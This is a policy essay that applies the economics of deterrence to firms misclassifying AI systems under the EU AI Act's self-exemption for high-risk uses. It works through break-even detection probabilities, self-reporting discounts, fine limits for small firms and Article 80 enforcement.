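# Deterring the misclassification of AI systems when detection is rare and fines are absent

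## When a wrong classification pays: the economics of deterrence

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) impose their costly duties only on systems in certain risk classes, and leave each firm to decide whether its own system falls into one of them. This decision is a self-classification. A misclassification is a self-classification that puts a system in a lower class than the law does, whether by mistake or knowingly. These laws are new and their enforcement is even more recent, but economists have studied the same kind of choice since the late 1960s, in work on crime, tax evasion and pollution. Most of their reasoning applies here. The main difference is that a misclassified system stays on the market, so the violation continues until somebody corrects it.

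A company that develops and sells software for ranking job applicants in the European Union is a provider under the EU's AI Act, and the employers who use the software are deployers. Hiring is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, so the software would normally count as a high-risk system, subject to the Act's main duties. However, Article 6(3) allows a provider to conclude that its system is not high-risk even though its use is on the list. A provider that reaches this conclusion saves the cost of the duties.

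A provider that classifies its own AI system gains from a lenient answer, which takes effect without anyone else checking it. An inspector deciding before sale would have examined the system and would gain nothing from leniency. When providers decide, the market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products and can order corrections and fines, gets involved only afterwards, if at all. It must first find the system and then show that the provider's answer was wrong. The provider therefore faces a gamble whose odds depend on the detection probability, p, which is the chance that an authority finds the violation during the system's life.

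### The break-even probability

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, a reprint of a 1968 essay) gives the standard analysis of such gambles, without any special theory of criminal character. A person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Let Y be the income from the offence, p the probability of punishment, f the money value of the punishment and U the person's utility function. The expected utility is then p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y), and raising either p or f lowers it. For someone indifferent to risk, this simplifies to Y − pf, so the offence pays when its income minus the expected penalty exceeds the income from the lawful alternative.

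Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo extended the argument to income tax in 1972. Their taxpayer chooses how much income to declare and pays a penalty rate on any undeclared income that an audit finds. Hiding some income pays if the chance of an audit times the penalty rate is below the ordinary tax rate. Tax evasion is closer to misclassification than burglary is, because the offence is a wrong statement about one's own affairs and because the penalty rate already includes the tax owed. *Implementing Environmental Regulation* (Heyes, 2000), a survey of research on enforcement, gives a simple rule for firms under environmental law, which is that a firm complies if compliance costs no more than the probability of an inspection times the fine.

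Misclassification needs one more term. Let c be the compliance cost, meaning what it costs the firm to meet the duties that a correct classification brings. Let F be the sanction, meaning the penalty a firm pays if the authority catches it, beyond the cost of complying from then on. A provider that classifies its system correctly pays c. A provider that misclassifies pays nothing if the authority never finds out. If the authority does find out, the provider pays F + c, because it must pay the fine and then do what it should have done at the start. Its expected cost is p(F + c), and misclassifying is the cheaper course when

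p(F + c) < c, or p < p* = c / (c + F).

The threshold p* is the break-even detection probability. Suppose, for illustration, that the duties cost €100,000. A fine of €100,000 puts p* at 50%, so misclassifying pays unless the authority finds at least half of all violations. A fine of €900,000 lowers p* to 10%, and a fine of €9.9 million lowers it to 1%. If the duties cost c and the authority detects violations with probability p, the fine must be at least c(1 − p)/p to remove the gain from misclassifying. An authority that finds one violation in twenty therefore needs a fine of nineteen times the compliance cost.

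With no fine, the detection probability needed to deter misclassification, p*, is 100%. A firm that the authority catches pays only what it would have paid anyway, so any chance of escape makes misclassifying worthwhile. Even if detection were certain, the firm would be no worse off for having tried.

The extra c also changes a well-known result. Becker pointed out that for risk-neutral offenders only the product of the detection probability p and the fine F matters. Halving p and doubling F does not change the number of offences, and since police and courts cost money while a fine only transfers it, the cheapest policy would be a tiny probability with an enormous fine. For a misclassifying firm, doubling p deters more than doubling F, because p multiplies the later compliance cost c as well as the fine. If c is still €100,000, F is also €100,000 and p is 30%, misclassifying has an expected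 cost of €60,000, compared with €100,000 for complying. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost to €90,000, so the firm still misclassifies, while doubling the detection probability raises it to €120,000, so the firm complies. The smaller the fine is relative to c, the more an authority gains from additional checks.

The evidence is mixed on whether real offenders respond more to the certainty of punishment or to its severity. Becker noted that many judges believe the probability of conviction deters more than the punishment does, and that in this model their belief implies that offenders like risk. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, general crime data tend to support the judges, while laboratory experiments find the opposite.

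### Three assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes the provider is risk-neutral. A risk-averse firm will comply at detection probabilities somewhat below p*, since it would rather pay a known sum than face a small chance of a large loss. This probably describes a start-up with one product better than a large company with hundreds, for which one fine matters little.

It also treats c as a single payment. In practice some duties recur, such as keeping records and monitoring a system in use, so a firm saves money for as long as it delays compliance. If the duties cost €25,000 a year for four years, and the authority is certain to discover the misclassification at the end of the third year, a firm that faces no fine or back-payment keeps the €75,000 it saved. With recurring costs, an authority without fines is therefore in a worse position than p* = 100% suggests, because even certain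 detection fails to deter unless it is immediate.

Finally, the formula assumes that complying late costs no more than complying early, which may well be false for AI systems. A provider that has to correct a product its customers already use might need to rebuild its records, repeat tests or change the model, and take the product off the market in the meantime. If late compliance costs k times c, the break-even probability p* becomes c/(kc + F). With k at 2 and no fine, p* falls from 100% to 50%. An order to correct is then a sanction even without a fine, and its size depends on how hard the system is to correct. Late compliance can also cost less than early compliance, if standards and compliance tools get cheaper while the firm waits.

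### Reporting a violation that is over

An authority can learn of violations it might not detect itself by offering a lower penalty to firms that come forward. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds such an offer to Becker's model. Self-reporting here means telling the authority about one's own violation, whether the law requires or rewards it. Someone who has committed a harmful act can report it and pay a reduced fine s, or keep quiet and pay the full fine F with probability p. A risk-neutral violator reports if s is no more than pF. If the full fine is €900,000 and the detection probability is 10%, the violator reports for any reduced fine up to €90,000.

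The authority can set the reduced fine for self-reporting at pF, the expected fine for violators who don't report. Violators then expect to pay the same as before, so deterrence does not change, but the authority no longer has to examine those who have reported. Violators who dislike risk are also better off, because they pay a certain amount instead of risking the full fine. Kaplow and Shavell conclude that for any enforcement scheme without self-reporting, there is one with it that produces the same behaviour at a lower enforcement cost. In their extended model, the cost of processing reports can cancel this saving if examinations are cheap or rare.

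How much work reports save also depends on how an authority finds violations. Police at a roadside see whatever passes, so they would need just as many officers if a driver confessed in advance to an illegal left turn. Misclassification falls under what Kaplow and Shavell call examination, in which the authority has to look into each party separately to learn whether there was a violation. Reports save more work under examination than in any other setting except a criminal investigation, where one confession ends the search.

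Arun Malik reached a more cautious conclusion in 1993, using a model in which pollution depends partly on chance, measurements are inaccurate, and auditing and punishing both cost money. As Heyes summarises it, self-reporting allows the regulator to audit firms less often but requires it to punish them more often, so the overall gain depends on which costs more.

The discount must be at least F(1 − p), so it has to be very large when detection is unlikely. The minimum is 90% of the fine in the example above and 99% if p is 1%. Kaplow and Shavell thought that discounts in practice were often modest even when the chance of punishment was well below one, and that this was one reason many violators stay silent. They added that some violators know from their own circumstances that detection is unlikely. Others underestimate the risk or do not know they have broken the law, such as a firm unaware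 that a chemical it uses is on the list of toxic substances. Similarly, a provider that has misread the definition of a high-risk system will not come forward for any discount until it learns of its mistake.

Kaplow and Shavell also account for examiners' mistakes, which matter here because classification calls for judgement. Examiners may accept a high-risk system as outside the class, which lowers p, the probability of detection. If the authority examines 15% of systems and wrongly accepts a third of the misclassified ones, p is 10%. Examiners may also wrongly judge a system to be high-risk, which could lead cautious firms to take on duties they do not owe.

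### Reporting a violation that continues

In this model the harmful act, such as a spill, is over by the time of the report, and only the fine remains to be settled. A misclassified AI system is still in use, so a provider that reports it must also start complying. Kaplow and Shavell do not work out this case, but their comparison can be extended to it by adding the compliance cost to both sides.

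A provider that comes forward pays the reduced fine and the compliance cost, s + c. A provider that keeps quiet expects to pay p(F + c), as before. It comes forward only if s + c is no more than p(F + c), which rearranges to

s ≤ pF − (1 − p)c.

For a past act, the limit was pF. It is now lower by (1 − p)c, the compliance cost that a firm can expect to avoid by staying silent. The table gives both limits for a compliance cost of €100,000 and a full fine of €900,000, where p* is 10%.

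| Detection probability | Highest reduced fine that brings a firm forward, past act | Highest reduced fine that brings a firm forward, continuing misclassification |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | €45,000 | None; the firm would need a payment of €50,000 |
| 10% | €90,000 | €0 |
| 15% | €135,000 | €50,000 |
| 30% | €270,000 | €200,000 |

With a full pardon (s = 0), the condition becomes c ≤ p(F + c). This is the break-even condition again, so the firm comes forward only if p is at least p*. A provider that misclassified on purpose did so because its p was below p*, so unless something has changed, it still expects to do better by staying silent. Coming forward would give up a good chance of never paying c in exchange for relief from a fine it considers unlikely.

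A full pardon therefore attracts two kinds of firm. The first misclassified by mistake and would have complied from the start had it understood the law and the odds. The second misclassified deliberately, but its p has since risen above p*, perhaps because the authority has begun checking its sector or an employee has threatened to talk. A higher F or a cheaper way of complying would have the same effect. An authority that offers leniency without also raising the chance of detection can expect to hear mainly from firms that made honest mistakes. Much of the evidence on this comes from voluntary disclosure programmes in taxation, which offer reduced penalties to violators who come forward.

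Innes (2000), in *Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement When Violators Have Heterogeneous Probabilities of Apprehension*, found that when violators differ in their risk of being caught, the best scheme aims to bring forward only those whose risk is high enough. In 1999, John Livernois and C. J. McKenna modelled something very like a continuing violation, in which a pollution-control machine has become unplugged and a firm that reports the fault has to plug it back in, at a cost. As Heyes describes the result, a regulator that punishes the fault too harshly gets fewer reports and more machines left unplugged, so a higher fine can lower compliance. Reporting depends on the gap between the penalty for a confessed violation and the penalty for a concealed one.

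Bringing more systems into compliance could also justify a deeper discount for self-reporting than the saved inspections alone would. Innes (1999), in *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*, observed that firms which report always clean up, whereas firms which stay silent do so only when the authority catches them. For AI systems, the equivalent of cleaning up is starting to comply. Each provider that comes forward brings a system under the law's safeguards that might otherwise have spent its whole life outside them.

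### Why a legislature cannot simply raise the fine

In theory, a large enough F makes p* as small as one likes, so an authority with few inspectors could deter nearly everyone by threatening ruinous fines. *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, a paper on deterrence theory, lists the standard reasons economists reject this approach: offenders may be risk-averse or differ in wealth, collecting fines costs money, punishment should fit the offence, and offenders spend resources on escaping detection.

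The hardest limit on a fine is the firm's wealth, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Raising the statutory maximum beyond that point adds no deterrence. A start-up worth €400,000 with a compliance cost of €100,000 can lose at most €400,000 if the authority catches it, so misclassifying is profitable when the probability of detection is below 25%, however high the statutory maximum. Large firms can also limit what they stand to lose. Heyes cites 1992 work by Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins on American companies that moved their most hazardous activities into subsidiaries with few assets, which limited their exposure to large judgments. Whether AI providers could do the same depends on how a law calculates its fines, particularly whether it counts the parent company's turnover.

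Proportionality also limits penalties, though less strictly. The economist Winston Harrington, writing about pollution control in 1988, warned that "severe but rarely used penalties might seem capricious and unfair". A court may well reduce a penalty of nine times the cost of compliance if it knows that hundreds of other firms did the same thing undetected. The F in the formula is the amount the firm expects to pay after any reduction or appeal. Heyes quotes a former head of the US Environmental Protection Agency as saying that four in five of the agency's decisions ended up in court.

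Higher fines also make hiding more profitable. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, studied violators who can spend money to lower their risk of being caught, and counted it as a further advantage of self-reporting that firms that confess no longer need to spend that money. The provider from the earlier example, with a compliance cost of €100,000 and a possible fine of €900,000, would comply if the detection probability were 15%, because misclassifying would cost it €150,000 on average. But if spending €30,000 on carefully worded product descriptions and a lawyer's opinion would cut the probability to 5%, misclassifying would cost €30,000 plus an average of €50,000. That is less than the cost of complying, so the provider would stop complying.

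In some models, stricter regulation can increase pollution. In an earlier paper, Heyes assumed that firms can make their plants harder to inspect, and found that more frequent inspections or heavier penalties may worsen a firm's environmental performance because firms respond by becoming more opaque. More thorough inspections have the opposite effect. Joseph Kambhu showed in 1989 that when firms can hire lawyers to reduce a fine, a stricter standard can lead violators to pollute more, because it makes hiring lawyers more worthwhile. These results depend on the exact form of each model and do not show that fines are useless, but they suggest that an authority checking classifications would do better with a few thorough examinations than with many light ones that a well-drafted file can pass.

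### Firms that comply although the sums say otherwise

If firms followed the formula, they would widely disobey weakly enforced laws. Harrington's 1988 article drew attention to evidence that this did not happen in American pollution control. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seldom pursued the violations it knew about, and the penalties it did obtain were small compared with the cost of compliance, yet firms complied most of the time. Connecticut, one of Harrington's examples, recorded about 800 violations in an average year and imposed penalties in 21 cases. These penalties averaged $221, which comes to less than $6 per recorded violation. Anthony Heyes and Neil Rickman later named this puzzle the Harrington paradox.

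Harrington's own explanation was that a regulator can gain leverage by treating firms according to their records. If compliance costs a firm 15 in each period and the largest lawful penalty is 10, the firm will violate every time, even if the regulator punishes every violation. The regulator can do better by sorting firms into two groups. It forgives violations by firms in good standing but moves the violators to a target group, where it inspects every firm, penalises every violation, and restores any complying firm to good standing. A firm in the target group can pay 10 in every period, or pay 15 to comply once and then violate without penalty in the next period, for an average of 7.5. It therefore alternates, complying half the time, and the regulator never collects a penalty. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, showed that this result depends heavily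 on the assumptions that all firms are alike and that the regulator knows their costs.

Heyes and Rickman's *Regulatory Dealing* offers another account, in which the regulator tolerates violations in one place in exchange for compliance in another. If the figures are the same and the firm has two plants, full enforcement would cost it 20 in penalties and produce no compliance. An unspoken agreement to comply at one plant and be left alone at the other would cost the firm 15, so it accepts.

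Neither mechanism transfers easily to AI classification, because both need a regulator that deals with the same firm repeatedly and knows what the firm is doing. A provider that has classified its system outside the regulated class has no inspection record and nothing to bargain over with the regulator.

A regulator's reputation could matter more. General deterrence is the effect of one firm's punishment on the behaviour of other firms, and the best-known estimate of its size comes from American water pollution. In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the plant that paid, so studies that follow only the fined plant would miss most of what a fine achieves. The two-thirds cut was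 from a low starting rate, as most plants were already obeying the law. Shimshack and Ward (2008) put the share in compliance with two major discharge limits at roughly 98% in an average month. They also found that enforcement led plants to cut discharges further than the law required.

A fine on one firm raises the p or the F that other firms perceive, but it is uncertain how much this would help with misclassification. Heyes reports that American states required 84% of water polluters, on average, to report their own emissions, so regulators often knew of a violation and plants were unsure only whether they would be fined. By contrast, the authority usually doesn't know when an AI system has been misclassified. A regulator's reputation also seems to fade. According to an EPA white paper, research suggests, but does not conclusively demonstrate, that general deterrence decays and has limited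 reach.

Firms may also misjudge the odds of being caught. *Optimal law enforcement with sophisticates and naïves* (Buechel, Feess and Muehlheusser, 2020) models a population in which some people track the real enforcement effort and others rely on fixed impressions. If enough people overestimate the effort, a welfare-maximising authority does best to keep it low and not disclose it. This deterrence lasts only while people keep overestimating the effort, and nobody knows what impression firms will form of enforcement under a new law with no record of fines.

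Some firms are honest even without enforcement. Heyes notes that statistical estimates of reporting behaviour typically predict some reporting even when every enforcement variable is set to zero. Chester Bowles, who ran price controls in the United States during the Second World War, held that 20% of firms will obey any rule, 5% will try to evade it, and the other 75% will obey as long as they think the 5% will get caught. *Building Better Compliance* points out that these numbers were never based on systematic research, though it finds some truth in the idea. If Bowles was even roughly right, an authority that never catches anybody risks noncompliance from the 75% as well as the 5%.

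Nyborg and Telle (2006), in *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, question the paradox that firms comply despite weak enforcement. They examined data from Norway, where inspectors came less than once a year, rarely fined the violators they found, and still saw few serious violations. They found that enforcement was lax for minor violations, which were common, but that firms that committed serious ones faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. Their working paper, *A dissolving paradox*, allows that the finding may hold only for Norway, but argues that the literature has not documented the paradox well anywhere else. Outside environmental law, Admati, Atkinson and Pfleiderer (2026), in *Profitable Misconduct*, judge that enforcement often fails to deter corporations from breaking the law and causing serious harm.

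Part of the paradox may also come from how regulators count compliance. Official statistics usually count a firm as compliant unless the agency has shown otherwise. Heyes cites a 1979 estimate by the General Accounting Office, the audit body of the US Congress, that only 3% of the sources recorded as fully compliant with air pollution limits actually were. This default applies even more strongly to self-classification, because a system that its provider has wrongly placed outside the regulated class may not appear in the authority's records at all.

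## The EU exemption for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act has two routes into its high-risk class. One covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The other is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses, and only this route has an exemption that providers grant themselves. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, gives examples of listed uses, including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates the credit of loan applicants. The provider of such a system has to manage its risks, check its training data, keep technical documentation and logs, build in human oversight, and assess the system against these requirements before selling it.

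The EU amended the Act in the summer of 2026, before most of these duties had taken effect, with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation postponed the duties, reduced the information providers must register and lowered the maximum fines for mid-sized companies. It did not change the exemption in Article 6(3) or the Article 80 procedure for dealing with providers who use the exemption wrongly.

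### The four conditions and the profiling rule

Article 6 treats every system in a listed use as high-risk by default. According to the European Commission's online edition of the provision, *Article 6*, a listed system is exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies when the system meets any one of four conditions.

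The first is that the provider intends the system to perform a narrow procedural task. Examples in the Act's preamble include turning unstructured data into structured data and spotting duplicates among a large number of applications. A recruitment tool that copies names and employment dates from CVs into a database would probably qualify.

The second condition covers systems that improve the result of a completed human activity, such as software that polishes the wording of a letter a recruiter has drafted. The third covers systems that detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from those patterns, as long as they do not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review. The preamble's example is a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading. In hiring, an example might be a program that reviews last year's shortlists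 and flags a recruiter whose choices look unusual.

The fourth condition covers systems that perform a task to prepare for an assessment, such as indexing, searching or translating files. This condition is the easiest to stretch, because almost any software that helps an employer choose runs before the employer decides. A tool that finds every CV mentioning a particular qualification is preparing the recruiter's assessment. If the tool returns the 20 best matches out of 2,000, the recruiter will probably never read the other 1,980, so it is hard to argue that the software had no material influence on the outcome.

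A listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. The Act uses the definition of profiling from data protection law, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as performance at work, reliability or behaviour. The applicant-ranking software from the previous section therefore cannot use the exemption, because it evaluates each applicant by scoring them. This rule makes an authority's work easier, because whether a product scores individuals is mostly a question of fact. However, a single update can make an exempt product high-risk. If the provider of the CV-copying tool adds a "match score", the tool loses the exemption, perhaps without anyone outside the company noticing.

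The Commission can add, change or delete conditions, but only on "concrete and reliable evidence" that the change is justified. That evidence would have to come from systems already on the market.

### What an exempt system leaves on file

A provider that relies on the exemption must document its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to a national authority on request. Under Article 49(2), it must also register itself and the system in a public EU database. In November 2025, the Commission proposed dropping this registration requirement as part of the Digital Omnibus. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, kept it, describing it in the preamble to the amending law as "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability".

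The legislators did shorten the form. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a consolidated text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows that they deleted two of its nine items: a short summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the product is on sale. The entry still includes the names of the provider and the product, the product's intended purpose and market status, and the condition on which the provider relies.

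Both deletions reduce the detection probability, p. An authority in Portugal can no longer pick out the exempt systems on sale there, and it can see that a provider claims a "preparatory task" but not why. To find out, it has to request the assessment from each provider separately. The provider saves very little, because it still has to write the full assessment that the deleted item summarized.

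Some misclassified systems do not appear in the database, because a provider that decides its product falls outside the listed uses does not have to assess or register it. That decision depends largely on the product's intended purpose, which the provider itself defines in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A company could sell a general tool for searching documents without mentioning recruitment in its brochure, while knowing that personnel departments buy it to sift applicants. Under Article 25, a customer that turns an ordinary system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes over the duties. The original provider does not have to help that customer if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one.

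A firm that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to deny that its system is on the high-risk list rather than claim an exemption. But the Act's definition of intended purpose includes advertising, so an authority can do little more than visit a company's website to compare what the company tells its customers with what it has registered, or with its failure to register.

### The draft guidelines

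Article 6 required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples of high-risk and non-high-risk systems, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed this date and published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) on 19 May. According to *EU Commission opens public discussion on draft guidelines*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the draft covers the conditions for the exemption, the profiling rule, and the provider's own assessment, registration and monitoring.

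The European Commission's guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems were not final as of September 2026. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) carries a notice that the Commission is still collecting feedback. The consultation ran until 23 July, and in September the Commission's web page for the draft, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still listed formal adoption as a future step.

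The guidelines will not be binding, even when final. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but that national authorities are expected to follow the Commission's reading. Article 80 strengthens that expectation by telling authorities to judge a provider's classification by the conditions in Article 6(3) and by the guidelines. A provider whose product closely matches an example listed as not high-risk will then have good grounds for its decision. If the product matches an example listed as high-risk, the provider will find it hard to call the decision an honest mistake, and under Article 80 the fine can depend on whether it was one.

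### What happens when an authority disagrees

Under the European Commission's *Article 80*, an authority that has "sufficient reason" to think an exempt system is high-risk evaluates it. If the evaluation confirms the suspicion, the authority orders the provider to bring the system into compliance and sets a deadline. The provider must correct the system everywhere in the EU. If the provider misses the deadline, the authority can restrict the system or take it off the market.

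Article 80 provides for fines if the provider misses the deadline for complying, or if the authority establishes that the provider misclassified the system "in order to circumvent" the requirements for high-risk systems. A provider that made an honest mistake, or whose dishonesty the authority cannot prove, pays only the cost of complying under Article 80 if it complies on time.

The Act can also be read more strictly. Article 99(4) allows fines for breaches of Article 16, which contains the general duties of providers of high-risk systems. A system that an authority reclassifies was high-risk all along, so its provider arguably breached Article 16 from the first sale, whatever it believed. However, if every misclassification were punishable in this way, Article 80 would not need its special rule about circumvention. The narrower reading therefore seems more likely, though no court has had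 to decide. A provider that never claimed the exemption and kept quiet about a listed use falls outside the wording of Article 80, so it might face the ordinary fine. This would partly make up for its lower chance of being found.

The maximum fine for breaching the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower of the two applies. The 2026 reform extended this lower limit to small mid-caps, which are companies that have just outgrown the definition of a medium-sized business. For a small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum fell from €15 million to €3 million.

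Giving an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, again whichever is lower for smaller firms. This rule could matter a good deal for exempt systems, because an authority would ask for the written assessment first. A wrong legal conclusion probably does not count as incorrect information, but a false account of what the software does would. The authority would not have to prove why the provider gave it.

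The deterrent is weaker for failing to write the assessment or to register. Article 99(4) does not list Articles 6(4) and 49(2) among the provisions whose breach leads to a fine of up to €15 million. Member states must set penalties for every infringement of the Act, so they can punish these failures too, but they do not have to set high fines and may choose measures such as warnings.

The rules are stricter for one group of providers. Since the reform, the AI Office, part of the Commission, has had sole charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and of AI inside very large online platforms and search engines. It can fine those providers for breaking any applicable provision, including ones that Article 99(4) leaves out, and it can impose the fine in its first decision that a system does not comply. On this wording, a provider could face a fine for an honest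 error even if it corrects the error promptly. The AI Office can also charge the provider for the cost of the investigation and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the provider obeys. But it may close a case without a fine by accepting binding commitments. A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model remains under its national authority and the gentler procedure.

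### A provider with €10 million in turnover

A small software company that sells a tool for screening job applicants and has a turnover of €10 million would face a maximum fine of 3% of turnover, or €300,000, for breaching the high-risk duties. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, a trade-news article by Mills (2026), reports that the Commission estimates the compliance cost, c, at €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This is a forecast of the additional cost per system. If it leaves out costs that a firm spreads over all its products, such as setting up a quality management system, a company with only one product would pay more.

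The table gives the break-even detection probability, p*, for both ends of that range.

| What the authority does if it finds the misclassification | Sanction F | p* if complying costs €23,850 | p* if complying costs €40,400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders correction only | €0 | 100% | 100% |
| Imposes a tenth of the maximum fine | €30,000 | 44% | 57% |
| Imposes the maximum, but can prove intent in only one case in four | €75,000 on average | 24% | 35% |
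| Imposes the maximum for a misleading reply | €100,000 | 19% | 29% |
| Imposes the maximum for breaching the duties | €300,000 | 7% | 12% |

Whether real detection rates reach these thresholds depends on how many systems the authorities check. Suppose an authority examines one registered system in twenty each year, a product stays on the market for four years, and examiners wrongly accept a third of the misclassified systems they look at. The chance of detection over the product's life is then about 13%. At the higher compliance cost, the maximum fine would barely deter this provider, and the smaller sanctions in the table would fall far short. A checking rate of one in twenty is also high for a new authority, and the calculation assumes that the system is in the database.

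The maximum fine falls with turnover, but the cost of complying mostly doesn't. For a start-up with a turnover of €1 million, the maximum is €30,000, so p* is 57% at the higher compliance cost even if the authority proves intent and imposes the maximum. On the wording of the Act, a company with no sales in the preceding financial year faces a maximum fine of zero, because the limit is 3% of turnover. It could misclassify on purpose without risking a fine for it, although an authority could still force its product off the market. To deter deliberate misclassification at a detection probability of 10%, the fine has to be at least nine times the compliance cost. If complying costs €40,400, that is €363,600, which a small firm can face only if its turnover exceeds about €12 million.

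The limit hardly constrains fines for large companies. With a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum fine is €30 million and p* is little more than one in a thousand. Deliberate misclassification is more likely to be profitable for small providers, because they face smaller fines and their products are harder to notice. The legislators lowered the limits for smaller firms to protect their economic viability, which is a reasonable aim, but this only saves money for firms that break the rules. Making compliance cheaper would help the honest firms and also lower p*. The reform does some of this, for example by simplifying technical documentation for small and mid-sized firms.

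Even without a fine, an order to correct can penalise a provider, because complying late can cost more than complying early. Under the Act's annex on assessment by outside bodies, for example, a provider whose system was trained on inadequate data must retrain it before applying for assessment again. Among the listed uses, this annex concerns biometric systems. But waiting could also make compliance cheaper. Companies that follow harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, can presume that they comply with the Act. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies had published one such standard, on quality management, and were still working on the others. A provider that waits a few years will probably have clearer instructions that are cheaper to follow.

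### The reward for coming forward

Article 99(7) lists the factors an authority should consider when it decides on a fine. Several favour firms that confess. These include how the infringement became known, in particular whether the firm itself reported it, how far the firm cooperated, and what it did to limit the harm. Other factors are the firm's size, whether it acted intentionally or negligently, and any financial benefit it gained or loss it avoided. Considering the financial benefit would let an authority set a fine that at least recovers what the firm saved by not complying.

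The Act does not specify the size of the discount, so a provider considering self-reporting cannot know whether it will take 10% or 90% off the fine. The previous section showed that the discount must be very large when detection is unlikely. If the company in the example faces a fine of €300,000, a compliance cost of €40,400 and a detection probability of 20%, it gains from coming forward only if the reduced fine is below about €27,700, a discount of more than 90%. At a detection probability of 10%, even a full pardon would not make coming forward worthwhile.

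The notification factor also gives providers very little reason to come forward. A provider that misclassified by mistake does not face a fine if it corrects the mistake on time, so it gains nothing from leniency and can do just as well by quietly starting to comply. Only a provider that misclassified on purpose has a fine to reduce, and to earn the reduction it would have to give the authority evidence in a case where the authority's main difficulty is proving intent. A lawyer would have trouble recommending this unless the discount were certain and close to complete.

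### Why nobody has paid such a fine

No provider has paid a fine for misusing the exemption, but this is not yet evidence of weak enforcement. The reform postponed the classification rules and the duties for listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 80 has applied since August 2026, but authorities have nothing to enforce with it until the classification rules apply. After that, an authority still has to find a system, evaluate it and, in most cases, wait for a deadline to pass, so the first fine could easily be years away.

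Under Article 111(2), as amended, high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties start are exempt from the Act unless their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. The exemption applies to the type and model rather than the individual copy, so a provider that lawfully sells one copy of a screening tool in November 2027 can keep selling the same tool without taking on any of the duties, as long as the design stays the same.

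Most AI products are updated often, so providers will have to decide whether each new version is a significant change. This is a second form of self-classification, with weaker safeguards than the Article 6(3) exemption, which at least requires providers to record their reasons and register. A provider that considers its updates too minor to count will believe it is outside the Act, so it has no reason to file anything. The cut-off date also gives companies an incentive to bring products to market before December 2027, even if the products are not ready.

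The Act has required each member state to name its national authorities since 2 August 2025, but some have been late. Almost a year later, the preamble to the amending law listed delays in establishing these authorities among the reasons for postponing the high-risk duties, but gave no figure for how many states were behind. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg also attributes the postponement partly to member states struggling to appoint enforcers. Even a count of appointments would reveal little about detection, since a country can name an existing agency without giving it anyone who knows how to examine an AI system. The European Union promised the AI Office "adequate resources" in the amended Act, but made this subject to the ordinary budget procedure.

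Member states must report their fines to the Commission every year, and the AI Office must publish its decisions, including the names of the companies and any penalties. This information should help other providers estimate their own risk. National authorities have no similar obligation to publish correction orders, so if most cases end with an order and no fine, other companies may hear very little about them.

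### Telling mistakes from evasion

The EU's approach makes sense if most misclassifications are honest mistakes, because there is little point in fining a company for misreading a difficult definition. The best-known evidence of this difficulty is a 2023 review by the appliedAI Institute for Europe, a German non-profit, of 106 AI systems used in companies. The institute classified 18% as high-risk and 42% as not high-risk, and could not decide about the other 40%, so the true share of high-risk systems could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%.

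The study is now mainly of historical interest. The institute worked from drafts of the Act, before legislators had agreed on the four conditions, and its systems were not a random sample of those on the market. Since then, the conditions and the draft guidelines have probably settled some of the unclear cases, though terms such as "preparatory task" have raised new questions. The study also measured how hard classification was for people with no stake in the answer, not how often providers get it wrong. Nobody can measure that before December 2027, when providers have to start documenting their reasons.

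Still, the figures give an idea of how common honest errors could be. If every provider of an unclear system had chosen the lenient class, and half of them had been wrong, 20% of the systems in the sample would have been misclassified without anyone acting in bad faith. That is more than the 18% that were plainly high-risk. An authority that investigated these cases would spend most of its time on companies it could not fine under Article 80, and would find it hard to pick out any deliberate evaders among them.

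Some evidence could separate providers that misclassify deliberately from those that misunderstand the rules. A provider that tells customers its software "finds your best candidates" but registers it as a tool for sorting documents will have difficulty explaining the difference. So will a provider whose product gives each applicant a score, since the profiling rule leaves little room for misunderstanding. A written assessment is good evidence of good faith if it predates the launch and discusses the hard points, but not if the company wrote it after the authority's letter arrived. An authority could also write to every provider in a sector, explain the rules clearly, and see who then changes their classification. Providers that did nothing could no longer easily claim that they had misunderstood.

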